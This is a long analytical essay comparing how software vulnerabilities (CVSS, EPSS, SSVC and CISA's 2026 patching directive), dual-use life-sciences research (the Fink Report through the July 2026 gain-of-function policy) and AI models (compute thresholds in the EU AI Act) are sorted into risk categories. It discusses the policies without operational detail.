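Empirical Security trains the model and sells support for it, so an outside test is useful. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used archived scores to work out which flaws EPSS and CVSS would each have selected 30 days after publication, with both lists the same length. For flaws published between March and December 2025, the EPSS list included 16 of the 40 it should have included, and the CVSS list included 5. For the first three months of 2026, EPSS included 3 of 11 and CVSS included 4, too few to tell the two systems apart.

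The weaker result is probably due to the flaws' age. The authors' own comparison includes old flaws with years of recorded attacks, while a month-old flaw gives the model little data to learn from. The problem with CVSS is that it gives too many flaws the same score. Of the 1,919 places on the 2025 CVSS list, 1,678 went to flaws chosen from a larger group that all scored 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule decided most of the list.

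An EPSS score is also the same for every deployer, because it estimates how likely it is that someone will exploit the flaw anywhere. The offline photo tool therefore gets the same score as the public web server. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* adds that EPSS does not account for a deployer's defences or the damage an attack would do.

### Rescoring the flaw for one system

CVSS has long had a set of optional questions for the deployer, the environmental metrics. They allow two kinds of change. The deployer can replace any of the eight base answers with one that fits the system, and can say how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter there. Low importance multiplies the weight of that loss by 0.5, medium leaves it alone and high multiplies it by 1.5. In version 3.1, when scope is unchanged, the first step of the calculation becomes:

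Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C × CR) × (1 − I × IR) × (1 − A × AR), with a maximum of 0.915

CR, IR and AR are the three multipliers. The rest of the formula stays as it was.

The libwebp flaw has a base score of 8.8. On a web server that resizes visitors' pictures, no victim has to open anything, so the deployer changes user interaction to "none". The server also holds valuable data, so the deployer sets all three multipliers to 1.5. The combined loss reaches its maximum, impact is 5.87, exploitability is 3.89, and the score rises to 9.8. The owner of the offline photo tool changes the attack vector to "local" and sets the multipliers to 0.5. Combined loss falls to 0.627 and impact to 4.02. With an exploitability of 1.83, the score is 5.9.

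A gap of nearly four points is an improvement on a single score of 8.8. But 5.9 is still too high for a tool that never opens a stranger's file, and it would fail the payment-card industry's limit of 4.0. The environmental metrics reuse the base questions, which don't cover where the files come from. The owner could lower the score to 0 by entering "none" for all three losses, but that requires already having decided that the flaw doesn't matter, so the calculation adds nothing.

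Adjusting the scores is also a lot of work. An office that runs 50 different systems and hears of 20 new flaws in a week has up to 1,000 scores to adjust.

### Ruling a flaw out

An integrator can save its customers much of this work by establishing once that a flaw has no effect in its product. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable format for publishing the result. A VEX statement names a product and a CVE and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. An issuer who chooses "not affected" can give one of five standard reasons:

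- the component isn't in the product;
- the component is there, but without the faulty code;
- the product never runs the faulty code;
- an attacker cannot control what reaches the faulty code;
- the product has a built-in protection that stops the attack.

A scanner that reads VEX can drop the alert without anyone having to read an advisory. But the deployer has to trust the issuer, which has a commercial reason to prefer "not affected", and a statement about one version may not hold for the next.

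Reachability analysis can support the third reason. A tool records the calls between all functions in the program and its libraries. It then follows those calls from the points where the program starts or accepts input. If no chain of calls leads to the faulty function, the program should never run it.

Mir and colleagues studied Maven packages and found that fewer than 3% of those a dependency check would flag had such a chain. The share may well be higher in finished programs, because their developers usually add a library intending to call it.

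The analysis can also wrongly clear a program. Some programs choose which function to call while they run, for example from a settings file or a plug-in, and the tool may miss the call. Others call code written in another language, like the 39 Python packages with a vulnerable library hidden inside them, and a tool that reads only Python code cannot follow those calls.

For the photo tool, reachability analysis instead overstates the risk. The tool runs the faulty function whenever its owner opens a WebP picture, so the flaw is reachable. The owner is still safe because no attacker controls the pictures, which is the fourth reason on the list. Only the owner knows this, and the firm that makes the tool cannot publish a VEX statement saying so because its other customers may open pictures from the internet.

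### A decision in place of a score

CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and published the first version of an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in 2019. Instead of a formula, it uses a decision tree, in which the user's answers to a short series of questions lead to an action. SSVC is "stakeholder-specific" because a component maker deciding whether to write a patch uses a different tree from a deployer deciding whether to install it.

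CISA (2022) published a version for deployers with five questions. Three concern the flaw: whether attackers are using it, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. The other two concern the organisation: how far its mission depends on the software, and how much a failure would hurt the public. The four possible outcomes range from "track", which means repairing the flaw during routine updates, to "act", which means senior managers should get involved and the repair should happen as soon as possible.

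Someone who disagrees with the tree's outcome can see which answer led to it, without having to work back through a formula as they would for a score of 5.9. But two of the tree's five questions require judgment, and an outsider can hardly check the answers to them.

### Four questions and a deadline

On 10 June 2026, CISA made a shorter version of SSVC compulsory. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, an order that civilian agencies of the US federal government have to follow. It replaces the 2021 order on the catalogue and a 2019 order on internet-facing systems. The CVSS score plays no part in its deadlines, as Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, points out. Agencies answer four questions, each with two possible answers:

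- Asset exposure: can untrusted people, or people without an account, reach the machine over a public network?
- Known exploitation: is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
- Automation: can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Technical impact: does the attacker get total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or something less?

The four questions have two possible answers each, and CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists a deadline for each of the sixteen combinations. The deadlines appear below with the two kinds of machine side by side. "Triage" means that the agency must also examine the machine for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

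| In the catalogue? | Automatable? | Control | Unexposed machine | Exposed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
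| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and triage | 3 days and triage |

Exposure changes the deadline in six of the eight rows, and no flaw on an exposed machine can wait for the next upgrade. The result can differ greatly from a CVSS ranking. Heartbleed, which scored 5.0 in 2014, is in the catalogue, and exploiting it is easy to automate. An agency that found it on a public server today would have three days to fix it, even if it rated the leaked memory as giving an attacker only partial control.

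Agencies had to start revising their procedures on the day of the order and finish by 9 August. The deadlines in the table apply to them from 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. According to Cybersecurity Dive, agencies must also label every device reachable from the internet and report their progress automatically, and CISA will review the deadlines every year to decide whether to shorten them.

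### One flaw on two machines

Suppose an agency has the libwebp library on two machines. One runs a public website and resizes pictures that visitors upload. The other processes the agency's own scanned documents, and nobody outside can connect to it. The flaw is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control. Suppose also that CISA has answered "no" to whether attacks can be automated, because in a browser a victim must first open a malicious page.

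Once the flaw is in the catalogue, the agency has three days to repair the public server and check it for a break-in, and 14 days to repair the internal machine. Before that, it would have had 14 days to repair the server and could have left the internal machine until its next major upgrade. If the agency disconnected the server from the internet, it would have 14 days to repair that machine too.

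But on a server that resizes uploads, no victim has to open anything, so an attacker could automate the attack. If CISA answers "yes" for that reason, the internal machine also has to be repaired and examined within three days, although no stranger can send it a picture. CISA publishes one answer per CVE, so for a flaw in a library it has to imagine a program that uses the library. Whoever writes the base score faces the same difficulty under FIRST's rule for libraries.

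The exposure question covers who can connect to a machine, but harmful files also reach machines when users fetch them. An office laptop with Chrome counts as unexposed because strangers cannot connect to it. Its user can still visit a malicious page, which is the attack described in the flaw's CVE record. With "no" for automation, the agency has 14 days to update the browser.

### What CISA cut from SSVC, and its reasons

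Verma and Hindman (2026), in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, describe two changes that CISA made to SSVC for the directive. The question about attacks used to have three answers: none known, attack code published, and attacks under way. Now it has two, depending on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, and published attack code counts only as a hint that attackers could automate the attack. CISA also replaced the questions about the organisation's mission and the public's well-being with one about exposure.

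The second cut is more serious because two public servers with the same flaw now have the same deadline, even if one takes emergency calls and the other shows the canteen menu. In the sum for total risk, the directive uses a rough guide to the probability of harm (p), but the only part of the harm's size (h) it includes is the difference between partial and total control of one machine.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, defended the directive for its "clear definitions, timelines and criteria", which he said would make agencies' work more predictable and help them plan their resources. There is a good case for this approach because CISA can check what an agency says about exposure. It already scans agencies' networks from outside, and agencies have to confirm every quarter which internet addresses and domain names they expose. CISA has no comparable way to check whether a server is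 essential to an agency's mission, and an agency short of time would have a reason to say it isn't. Wunder and colleagues found that experienced people often disagree even about the much narrower questions in CVSS. Verma and Hindman, whose firm Securin sells a more elaborate ranking, accept that a rule for the whole government has to be simple and open to audit.

The old rule, which gave agencies two weeks to repair newer flaws in the catalogue and six months for older ones, was not working well either. According to a Verizon report on data breaches that CISA officials cite in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations of all kinds fully repaired only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair took 43 days. When CISA tried the new table on one large agency, about 1% of the flaws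 fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. If other agencies are similar, the directive greatly reduces the amount of urgent work.

People can still misread a table of sixteen combinations. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a customer guide the security firm published the next day, puts every catalogued flaw that gives attackers total control under the three-day limit, whatever the exposure. But the table allows 14 days if the machine is unexposed and attackers cannot automate the attack.

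### The answer only the deployer has

CISA says it publishes answers to the three questions about the flaw for every CVE, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* reports that only 45.8% had answers when the directive came out. For the rest, agencies have to judge automation and impact themselves. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, benefits from drawing attention to this gap because it sells answers for 90% of CVEs, but Carpenter and Securin also report that many CVEs lack them. NIST promised in June to add CISA's answers to the National Vulnerability Database, which will make them easier to find. Somebody still has to write the missing answers, and there are about twice as many new CVEs this year as last year.

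Attackers can also exploit a flaw before CISA adds it to the catalogue. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, observes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover this case. Until CISA lists the flaw, an agency has to answer "no" and gets the longer deadline.

CISA and others could close these gaps with more work, but no central body can determine an agency's exposure. The agency has to know which machines it owns, which of them outsiders can reach today, and which contain the vulnerable component. For a library, the last may be the hardest to determine, as it was for libwebp when the flaw's record listed only Chrome.

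According to Automox, which sells patching software, a machine counts as exposed if any detection method shows that outsiders can reach it. This is a sensible rule for doubtful cases, because a mistake only makes the agency patch sooner than it needed to. But a machine missing from the inventory has no deadline, because nobody answers the four questions for it. A typical example is a forgotten test server that someone once opened to the internet, which is also the kind of machine attackers look for. CISA's outside scans will find some of these machines, but only at addresses the agency has told CISA about.

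### Three days with a small team

Cybersecurity Dive reports that many agencies, including some large departments, have small security teams and an incomplete view of their own equipment. The directive is hardest for these agencies to follow, because they have the same three days as an agency with a large team and a good inventory, which can look up its exposed machines in minutes, but they have to find theirs first.

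These are calendar days. The first flaw covered by the directive was in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway that connects mobile devices to an organisation's network. Ivanti disclosed it on Tuesday 9 June, CISA added it to the catalogue on Thursday, and the repair was due on Sunday. In October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported a similar deadline for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

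The check for a break-in takes more skill than the repair. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, sets out the timetable that CISA recommends, counted from the moment a flaw enters the catalogue:

| Hours | Task |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Find out whether the flaw needs triage, and call in the response team |
| 2–24 | Save evidence that would vanish if the machine lost power, then install the patch |
| 6–24 | Isolate the affected systems without alerting the intruder |
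| 24–48 | Search the evidence for stolen data, hidden access and movement to other machines |
| 48–72 | Write a report and recommend what to do next |

A team of three people who also run the agency's email would struggle to do this once, let alone every few weeks. Sometimes the vendor needs more than three days to produce a patch, and the agency must then disconnect a machine it may depend on. The Wiley note calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

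Chris Butera, who leads CISA's cybersecurity division, replied that agencies have had 180 days to prepare, that CISA will help those that struggle, and that deferring minor repairs should free the necessary time. He told reporters that "defenders cannot afford to take weeks" to patch systems that attackers can break into automatically and in bulk. The 1% figure supports his argument, but it comes from one large agency. A small agency with most of its machines on the internet could have a much higher share, and nobody has published a figure for such an agency.

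### Flaws that work together

The table treats each flaw separately, but attackers often use one flaw to get into a network and another to move through it. Verma and Hindman describe two real flaws, neither of them in the catalogue. The first, in IBM's web server software, lets an attacker run commands on a machine that faces the internet. The second, in the part of Windows that checks users' identities, lets someone already inside gain higher privileges. Verma and Hindman argue that an agency may put off repairing both, although an attacker on the internet could combine them to take control of the whole network.

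The example is weaker than they suggest, because an agency cannot put off fixing the first flaw for long. That flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, so an attacker probably needs no account and no help from a victim. If attackers can automate the attack and it gives them total control, the agency has three days to fix an exposed machine, whether or not the flaw is in the catalogue. The objection does hold for the second flaw. Its fix can wait for the next major upgrade, which may be years away, if the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated.

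Defenders of the table can correctly answer that repairing the outer machine breaks this chain. But attackers also get inside networks with stolen passwords and fraudulent emails, and the second flaw is just as useful to them then. Carpenter thinks the vast majority of exploitation happens on public-facing systems. That would justify repairing those systems first, but not leaving the inner flaw in place indefinitely. The risk from the inner flaw depends on the chance of an attack once somebody is inside, which the table has no column for.

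CISA's guide to the earlier SSVC tree already discusses chains of flaws, under the question about automation. Verma and Hindman say that SSVC's guidance was to judge the whole chain when an attack needs one. They want any machine with two flaws that form such a chain to get the shorter deadline.

Doing this by hand would be a large job. A network with 40 open flaws has 780 possible pairs, and each would have to be checked to see whether one flaw gives an attacker what the other requires. Most pairs are no use to an attacker, because the machines cannot connect to each other or the combination gains the attacker nothing new. To rule those out, the agency needs a current map of its machines and the connections between them, which agencies with poor inventories don't have.

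## Reviewing research that others could turn to harm

Research results, like minor software flaws, can do more harm in combination than alone. A paper on how a virus passes between animals harms nobody by itself. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic with it would also need the virus, a laboratory, and practical skills that no paper teaches. A vaccine developer might use the same paper to prepare for an epidemic. The scientists who publish it are like component makers, and everyone who builds on it is like an integrator. The scientists usually know even less about their integrators than software library maintainers do, and they cannot fix a problem by issuing a patch. Reviewers therefore try to judge dangerous research before it starts.

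### Seven experiments of concern

The US system grew out of the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink Report after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired its committee. The committee named seven "experiments of concern" with microbes and said other scientists should discuss them before anyone carries them out or, failing that, before a journal publishes them in full. These experiments would defeat a vaccine, create resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new hosts, hide it from diagnostic tests, or make it usable as a weapon.

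Under the committee's plan, scientists would state on an existing safety form whether their project fell into one of these classes. Their institution's biosafety committee would weigh the benefits against the dangers, then approve the project or pass it to a national committee. The hardest cases might go to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Fink's committee wanted the review this early because scientists often share results with colleagues and at conferences long before they submit a paper. It left publication decisions to the journals. It also favored regular contact between scientists and officials over searching for areas of research to prohibit, according to the conclusions of the National Academies report.

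The committee thought it unwise to predict the benefits and harms of research too broadly or too far ahead, so it included only experiments that were possible with existing techniques or with advances it could foresee. Anyone who rates a component before knowing its use needs a similar limit. The official definition that followed also contains one.

### How far ahead "directly" reaches

Almost any biological discovery could eventually help someone do harm. In slides for a meeting of research universities, Patterson (2012) concedes that most life-sciences research could count as dual-use. The government wanted to single out the research that others could readily misuse, which it called dual-use research of concern.

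Its 2012 definition covers research that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that "could be directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat with broad consequences, for example to public health, agriculture or national security. The phrase came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that the government set up after the Fink Report, and was already in the board's *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006). The wording in NSABB (2009) is "directly misapplied by others", which makes clear that the harm depends on someone other than the scientist.

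The word "directly" limits how many further steps a reviewer has to imagine. Suppose people could develop any result in ten directions, and each of those in ten more. A reviewer who looks one step ahead has ten uses to consider, and one who looks three steps ahead has a thousand. A committee can discuss ten uses in an afternoon, but it cannot discuss a thousand, even though the worst one may be among them.

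The word "directly" in the definition of dual-use research of concern limits which harms a reviewer should count, as "reasonable" does in FIRST's reasonable worst case for software libraries, but it comes with less guidance. The definition doesn't specify how many steps count as direct, or whose skills the reviewer should assume. A misuse that takes a government weapons laboratory one step may take an amateur twenty.

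The number of steps between a result and harm also shrinks with time. Reviewers judge a result "on current understanding" at the time of the review, but a result that is five steps from harm today may be one step away after other scientists publish the four in between. By then the first paper has been available for years, and no procedure requires anyone to review it again.

The government reworded the test in 2024. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* gives the new version, under which research is of concern if others could misapply it "with no, or only minor, modification". Reviewers now had to judge how much modification was needed instead of the number of steps. The new definition also dropped the word "broad" before "potential consequences", so a threat no longer had to be widespread to count.

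### The ferret influenza papers

The NSABB's most famous case began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. In December the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions but to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

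Opponents of this advice argued that health agencies needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers, heard new information and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by twelve to six for publishing Fouchier's, and both appeared within months. Researchers in the field had voluntarily stopped such work. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they resumed in early 2013, shortly before the government released further rules.

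The board gave opposite advice on the same experiments within four months. The papers and the evidence had changed in that time, so the reversal isn't a clean test of the board's consistency, but a third of the members who voted on Fouchier's paper still disagreed with the rest. The board also had to decide at the stage Fink's committee had warned about, when the experiments were finished and many colleagues already knew the results.

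### A list of microbes and a list of effects

The government issued its first policy in March 2012, while the dispute continued. Agencies had to check whether the research they funded involved one of 15 listed microbes and toxins, including H5N1, whether it could produce one of seven listed effects, which closely resembled the Fink Report's, and whether it met the definition of dual-use research of concern. Only research that met all three criteria needed a plan to reduce the risk. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for the first review.

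The list made the first question easy, because a biosafety officer could clear most proposals by reading the name of the microbe, without considering anyone's intentions. But the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from ASPR, the US health department's office for emergency preparedness, acknowledges that research outside the list "may also constitute" research of concern. Institutions could choose to review such research, but the federal government would not oversee those reviews.

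A Canadian experiment soon showed the limits of relying on a list. Virologists at the University of Alberta had recreated horsepox, a virus that scientists believed extinct. The work became known in 2017, and the journal *PLOS ONE* published their paper in January 2018. An American drug company had paid for it, hoping to make a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents, but the policies would not have applied even with a longer list, because the laboratory was outside the United States and the money was private.

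Critics feared that the method for recreating horsepox would help someone recreate smallpox, a related virus that health workers eradicated in the 1970s. Whether this makes the horsepox paper "directly" misusable depends on whether its result is taken to be the method or the virus. If the result is the method, misuse may require only a change of target, but if it is the virus, which causes a mild animal disease, someone would still have a long way to go. Judging research by a list of microbes favours the second view, because such a list names the product of an experiment and not the method.

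### Two attempts at a broader test

In December 2017 the government added a framework for research that might create "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Reviewers had to judge whether a microbe was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, rather than check it against a list. NIH staff screened applications and chose which to send to a higher committee in the health department. Critics told The Spokesman-Review that the process was largely secret and left out privately funded work. One called it "kind of a black box", which made it difficult for researchers.

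The covid pandemic exposed a problem with the description, because the virus killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected and still caused a global catastrophe (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). A reviewer in 2018 who looked only for highly lethal microbes could have missed a similar one. The NSABB proposed broader criteria in early 2023, and scientists disagreed over whether they would cover too many harmless studies or still miss dangerous ones.

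According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy of May 2024 covered more experiments than before but fewer than the government had proposed the previous year. It combined the two sets of rules, with one category for dual-use research of concern and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It also covered more microbes. Texas Tech University's *Research Subject to Category 1 Oversight* repeats the official reason, that other agents could also threaten health, food or the economy "when manipulated in certain ways".

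Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach as too weak, gave the policy an A minus (quoted in Zimmer and Mueller, 2024) and called it much clearer and more specific than the old guidance. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump withdrew it that month with an executive order that called for stricter rules.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

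The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It also replaces the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. The policy centres on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means research that gives a microbe or toxin more dangerous properties. To count, a project must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

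The outcomes are close to the Fink Report's experiments of concern.

| Fink Report, 2004 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defeats a vaccine | Disrupts immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Creates resistance to useful drugs | Creates resistance to treatment or prevention, or helps the agent evade detection |
| Evades diagnosis or detection | Part of the outcome above |
| Makes a microbe more harmful | Makes the agent's consequences more harmful |
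| Increases transmission | Increases stability, transmission or ability to spread |
| Alters the range of hosts | Alters the range of hosts, or the tissues the agent infects |
| Makes an agent usable as a weapon | No separate outcome |
| No separate class | Makes people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No separate class (recreating smallpox is an example under weapons) | Recreates an eradicated or extinct agent |

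Biologists consider much the same kinds of experiments dangerous as they did 22 years ago, but the response to them is now much stricter. Fink's committee wanted scientists to discuss these experiments, and the government now refuses to fund them if the second condition also holds.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | None |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which *could* lead to one of the outcomes and to serious consequences | Possible after an independent board has checked that the project isn't in the prohibited category |
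| Research in a "country of concern", or abroad by a person or institution of concern | None |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after an assessment of the threat and of the institution |

The difference between a ban and a review therefore depends on whether an outcome is a "substantial risk" or merely a possibility. Under the policy, an outcome is "potential" if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define "substantial", and it gives no percentages for either term.

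The new definition also no longer limits how many steps a reviewer can imagine between the research and the harm. The 2012 definition covered results that others could misapply directly, and the 2024 one covered results they could misapply with minor changes, but the new one requires only that serious consequences "could result". These include an "information hazard", meaning harm from the knowledge itself. The horsepox work would now fall under the last of the seven outcomes. A reviewer would still have to decide how many steps from horsepox to smallpox to consider, with less guidance than before.

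### Who decides

The scientist who leads a project must first state in writing whether it meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and a review committee at the institution, with at least five expert members, write a short analysis of risks and benefits before applying for funding. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single national board then examines these and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. The funding agency makes the final decision.

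The plan must set out changes to the experiment that ensure nobody does dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the policy's definitions, it is also not a plan for allowing "potential" research of this kind, even though the board is there to consider such research. Agencies will have to explain what a successful application looks like.

Scientists who answer "no" do not go before the board, although the funding agency still looks at their answers. The board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, so a mistaken "no" has at least a three-in-four chance of escaping the audit. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited research can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. A cautious scientist who isn't sure can answer "yes" and accept months of delay, or choose another subject.

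The ban does not cover private research without federal support. The government says that stopping all such work would require new legislation. But an institution that receives federal money must check all its life-sciences research against the definitions and report any risky private projects each year to its main funding agency. An American university that took a company's money for work like the horsepox project would have to report it, but the University of Alberta would not unless it had US funding.

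The ban does not cover projects that develop models and software, or even design new biological agents on a computer, unless they involve a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or alter the agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that there is no prohibition on using AI in hazardous projects. The policy in effect distinguishes between a component, such as a digital design, and the system built from it.

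### Waiting for the guidance

Much depends on guidance for institutions, which no agency appears to have published by 4 December. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the national board and until 17 November to publish the guidance, although its introduction mentions 180 days, which would mean mid-January 2027. On 4 December, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still said the guidance would come within 120 days of a July date.

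The delay holds up research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the formal notice to researchers, keeps every project that NIH flagged in 2025 on hold until the guidance and the board are in place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that there are 40 such projects and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

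Two committees could disagree about a tuberculosis study without either misreading the policy. A study that makes a strain resistant to one drug clearly matches an outcome on the list. One committee might decide that no serious consequences could follow, because doctors have other drugs and an escaped strain would spread slowly. Another might decide that they could, because an escape could burden a city's hospitals, and the policy gives a surge in hospital admissions as an example of a serious consequence.

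### Whether two institutions would agree

Nobody seems to have given the same set of proposals to several review committees and compared their answers, as Wunder and colleagues did with software flaws and CVSS users. The closest study is Gillum, Knight and Vogel's *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025), which looks at the 2024 policy. In October 2024 they brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists from American universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories for two days to discuss the policy in small groups, then analysed more than 200,000 words of transcripts.

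Participants supported the policy's aims but found its language ambiguous and its key terms unclear. Some said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". One asked for clearer communication so that institutions would not apply the same rules differently. Participants also wanted practical examples. CVSS users have such examples but still disagreed a good deal.

These are predictions of disagreement, not measurements. The participants were invited and were discussing a policy that hadn't taken effect, so practice might have cleared up some of the confusion. But Lipsitch had praised this policy for its clarity. If the people who would have to apply it expected to interpret it differently from one another, the 2026 definition, which relies more on judgement, is unlikely to produce more agreement without very good guidance.

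### Lists against judgement

According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), officials wanted the change to replace "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard, hold scientists and institutions to account, and restore public trust. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in a newspaper article that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

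The argument for abandoning the list is sound, because nature and laboratories both produce microbes that nobody thought to include. Horsepox showed that an unlisted microbe can matter because of what people learn from it. A single national board may also become more consistent than hundreds of local committees, since it can compare each project with earlier ones.

The claim to have removed subjectivity is much weaker. Checking whether a microbe is one of 15 on a list takes almost no judgement, but deciding whether something "could result in significant negative societal consequences" requires forecasting other people's behaviour. CISA moved away from a fixed score in the same summer, but it replaced the score with four questions that have two possible answers each.

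Lipsitch now expects the policy to fall anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest for environmental journalists, quotes him alongside Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who takes the harsher view that the policy aims to chill all infectious disease research. The policy's wording allows either error. An agency that reserves the ban for projects almost certain to produce a pandemic virus would prohibit almost nothing, while one that applies it to any project with a remote chance of doing so could stop ordinary work on drug resistance.

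The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society warns that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The policy allows for this concern, since reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medicines and vaccines against the possible harm. This makes the outcome still harder to predict, because two equally dangerous projects can receive different verdicts if one promises a better vaccine.

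The Fink committee warned in 2004 that "inevitably general and vague categories" could frighten scientists away from useful work on biological defence. It thought this was a greater danger at the time than the accidental publication of something harmful. The committee was arguing about secrecy rules for publications, not funding bans, and the balance may have shifted since then. But its point about vagueness applies even more strongly when a laboratory can lose five years of funding over a wrong answer.

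Combining the two approaches would probably work better than using either alone. Agencies could publish a list of cases that always need review and another of routine experiments that never do, and leave the rest to the board. The policy doesn't prevent agencies from putting such lists in their guidance, and the board's decisions would give them a reason to revise the lists each year.

### An index of biological AI tools

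The ban doesn't cover purely computational work, so it gives little help in judging which biological software is dangerous. In September 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to answer that question with their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. These tools are AI models that biologists use for tasks such as predicting how a protein will behave or designing a new one. They are more specialised than the foundation models that developers test against capability thresholds.

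The index rates leading tools by how much their abilities could help someone who wanted to cause harm, and considers how easily people can obtain them. It placed 13 of the 57 tools (23%) in the highest group, which calls for the most urgent attention. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and run them.

The 23% applies only to leading tools, and the share among all biological software may well be lower. A high rating also describes a tool's potential for misuse, not the chance that misuse will happen. A protein-design tool gets the same rating whether its user is a drug company that answers to customers or a stranger who may have no laboratory. The rating also doesn't measure the tool's marginal risk, which is small if an equally capable one is already free to download.

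A rating comes too late to control who has the eight open tools, but it can still help people who control a later step, such as the sale of synthetic DNA. In June 2026, according to Nextgov, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in calling on lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online DNA orders. A DNA supplier can check an ordered sequence without knowing which tool produced the design.

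## Sorting AI models into risk tiers before they are deployed

A DNA supplier can check each order separately, but the developer of a foundation model has to choose safeguards for millions of uses at once, usually before any of them has begun. Developers and lawmakers therefore sort models into tiers. Models in higher tiers need stronger safeguards or closer supervision, regardless of who uses them. A model's tier depends on how much computing its training took, how it performs in tests of dangerous abilities, or both.

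### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to improve it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

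Such a model would just exceed the threshold in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risk means serious effects on health, safety, rights or the European market that can spread through the many products built on a model. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding the threshold, or of learning that the model will exceed it. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

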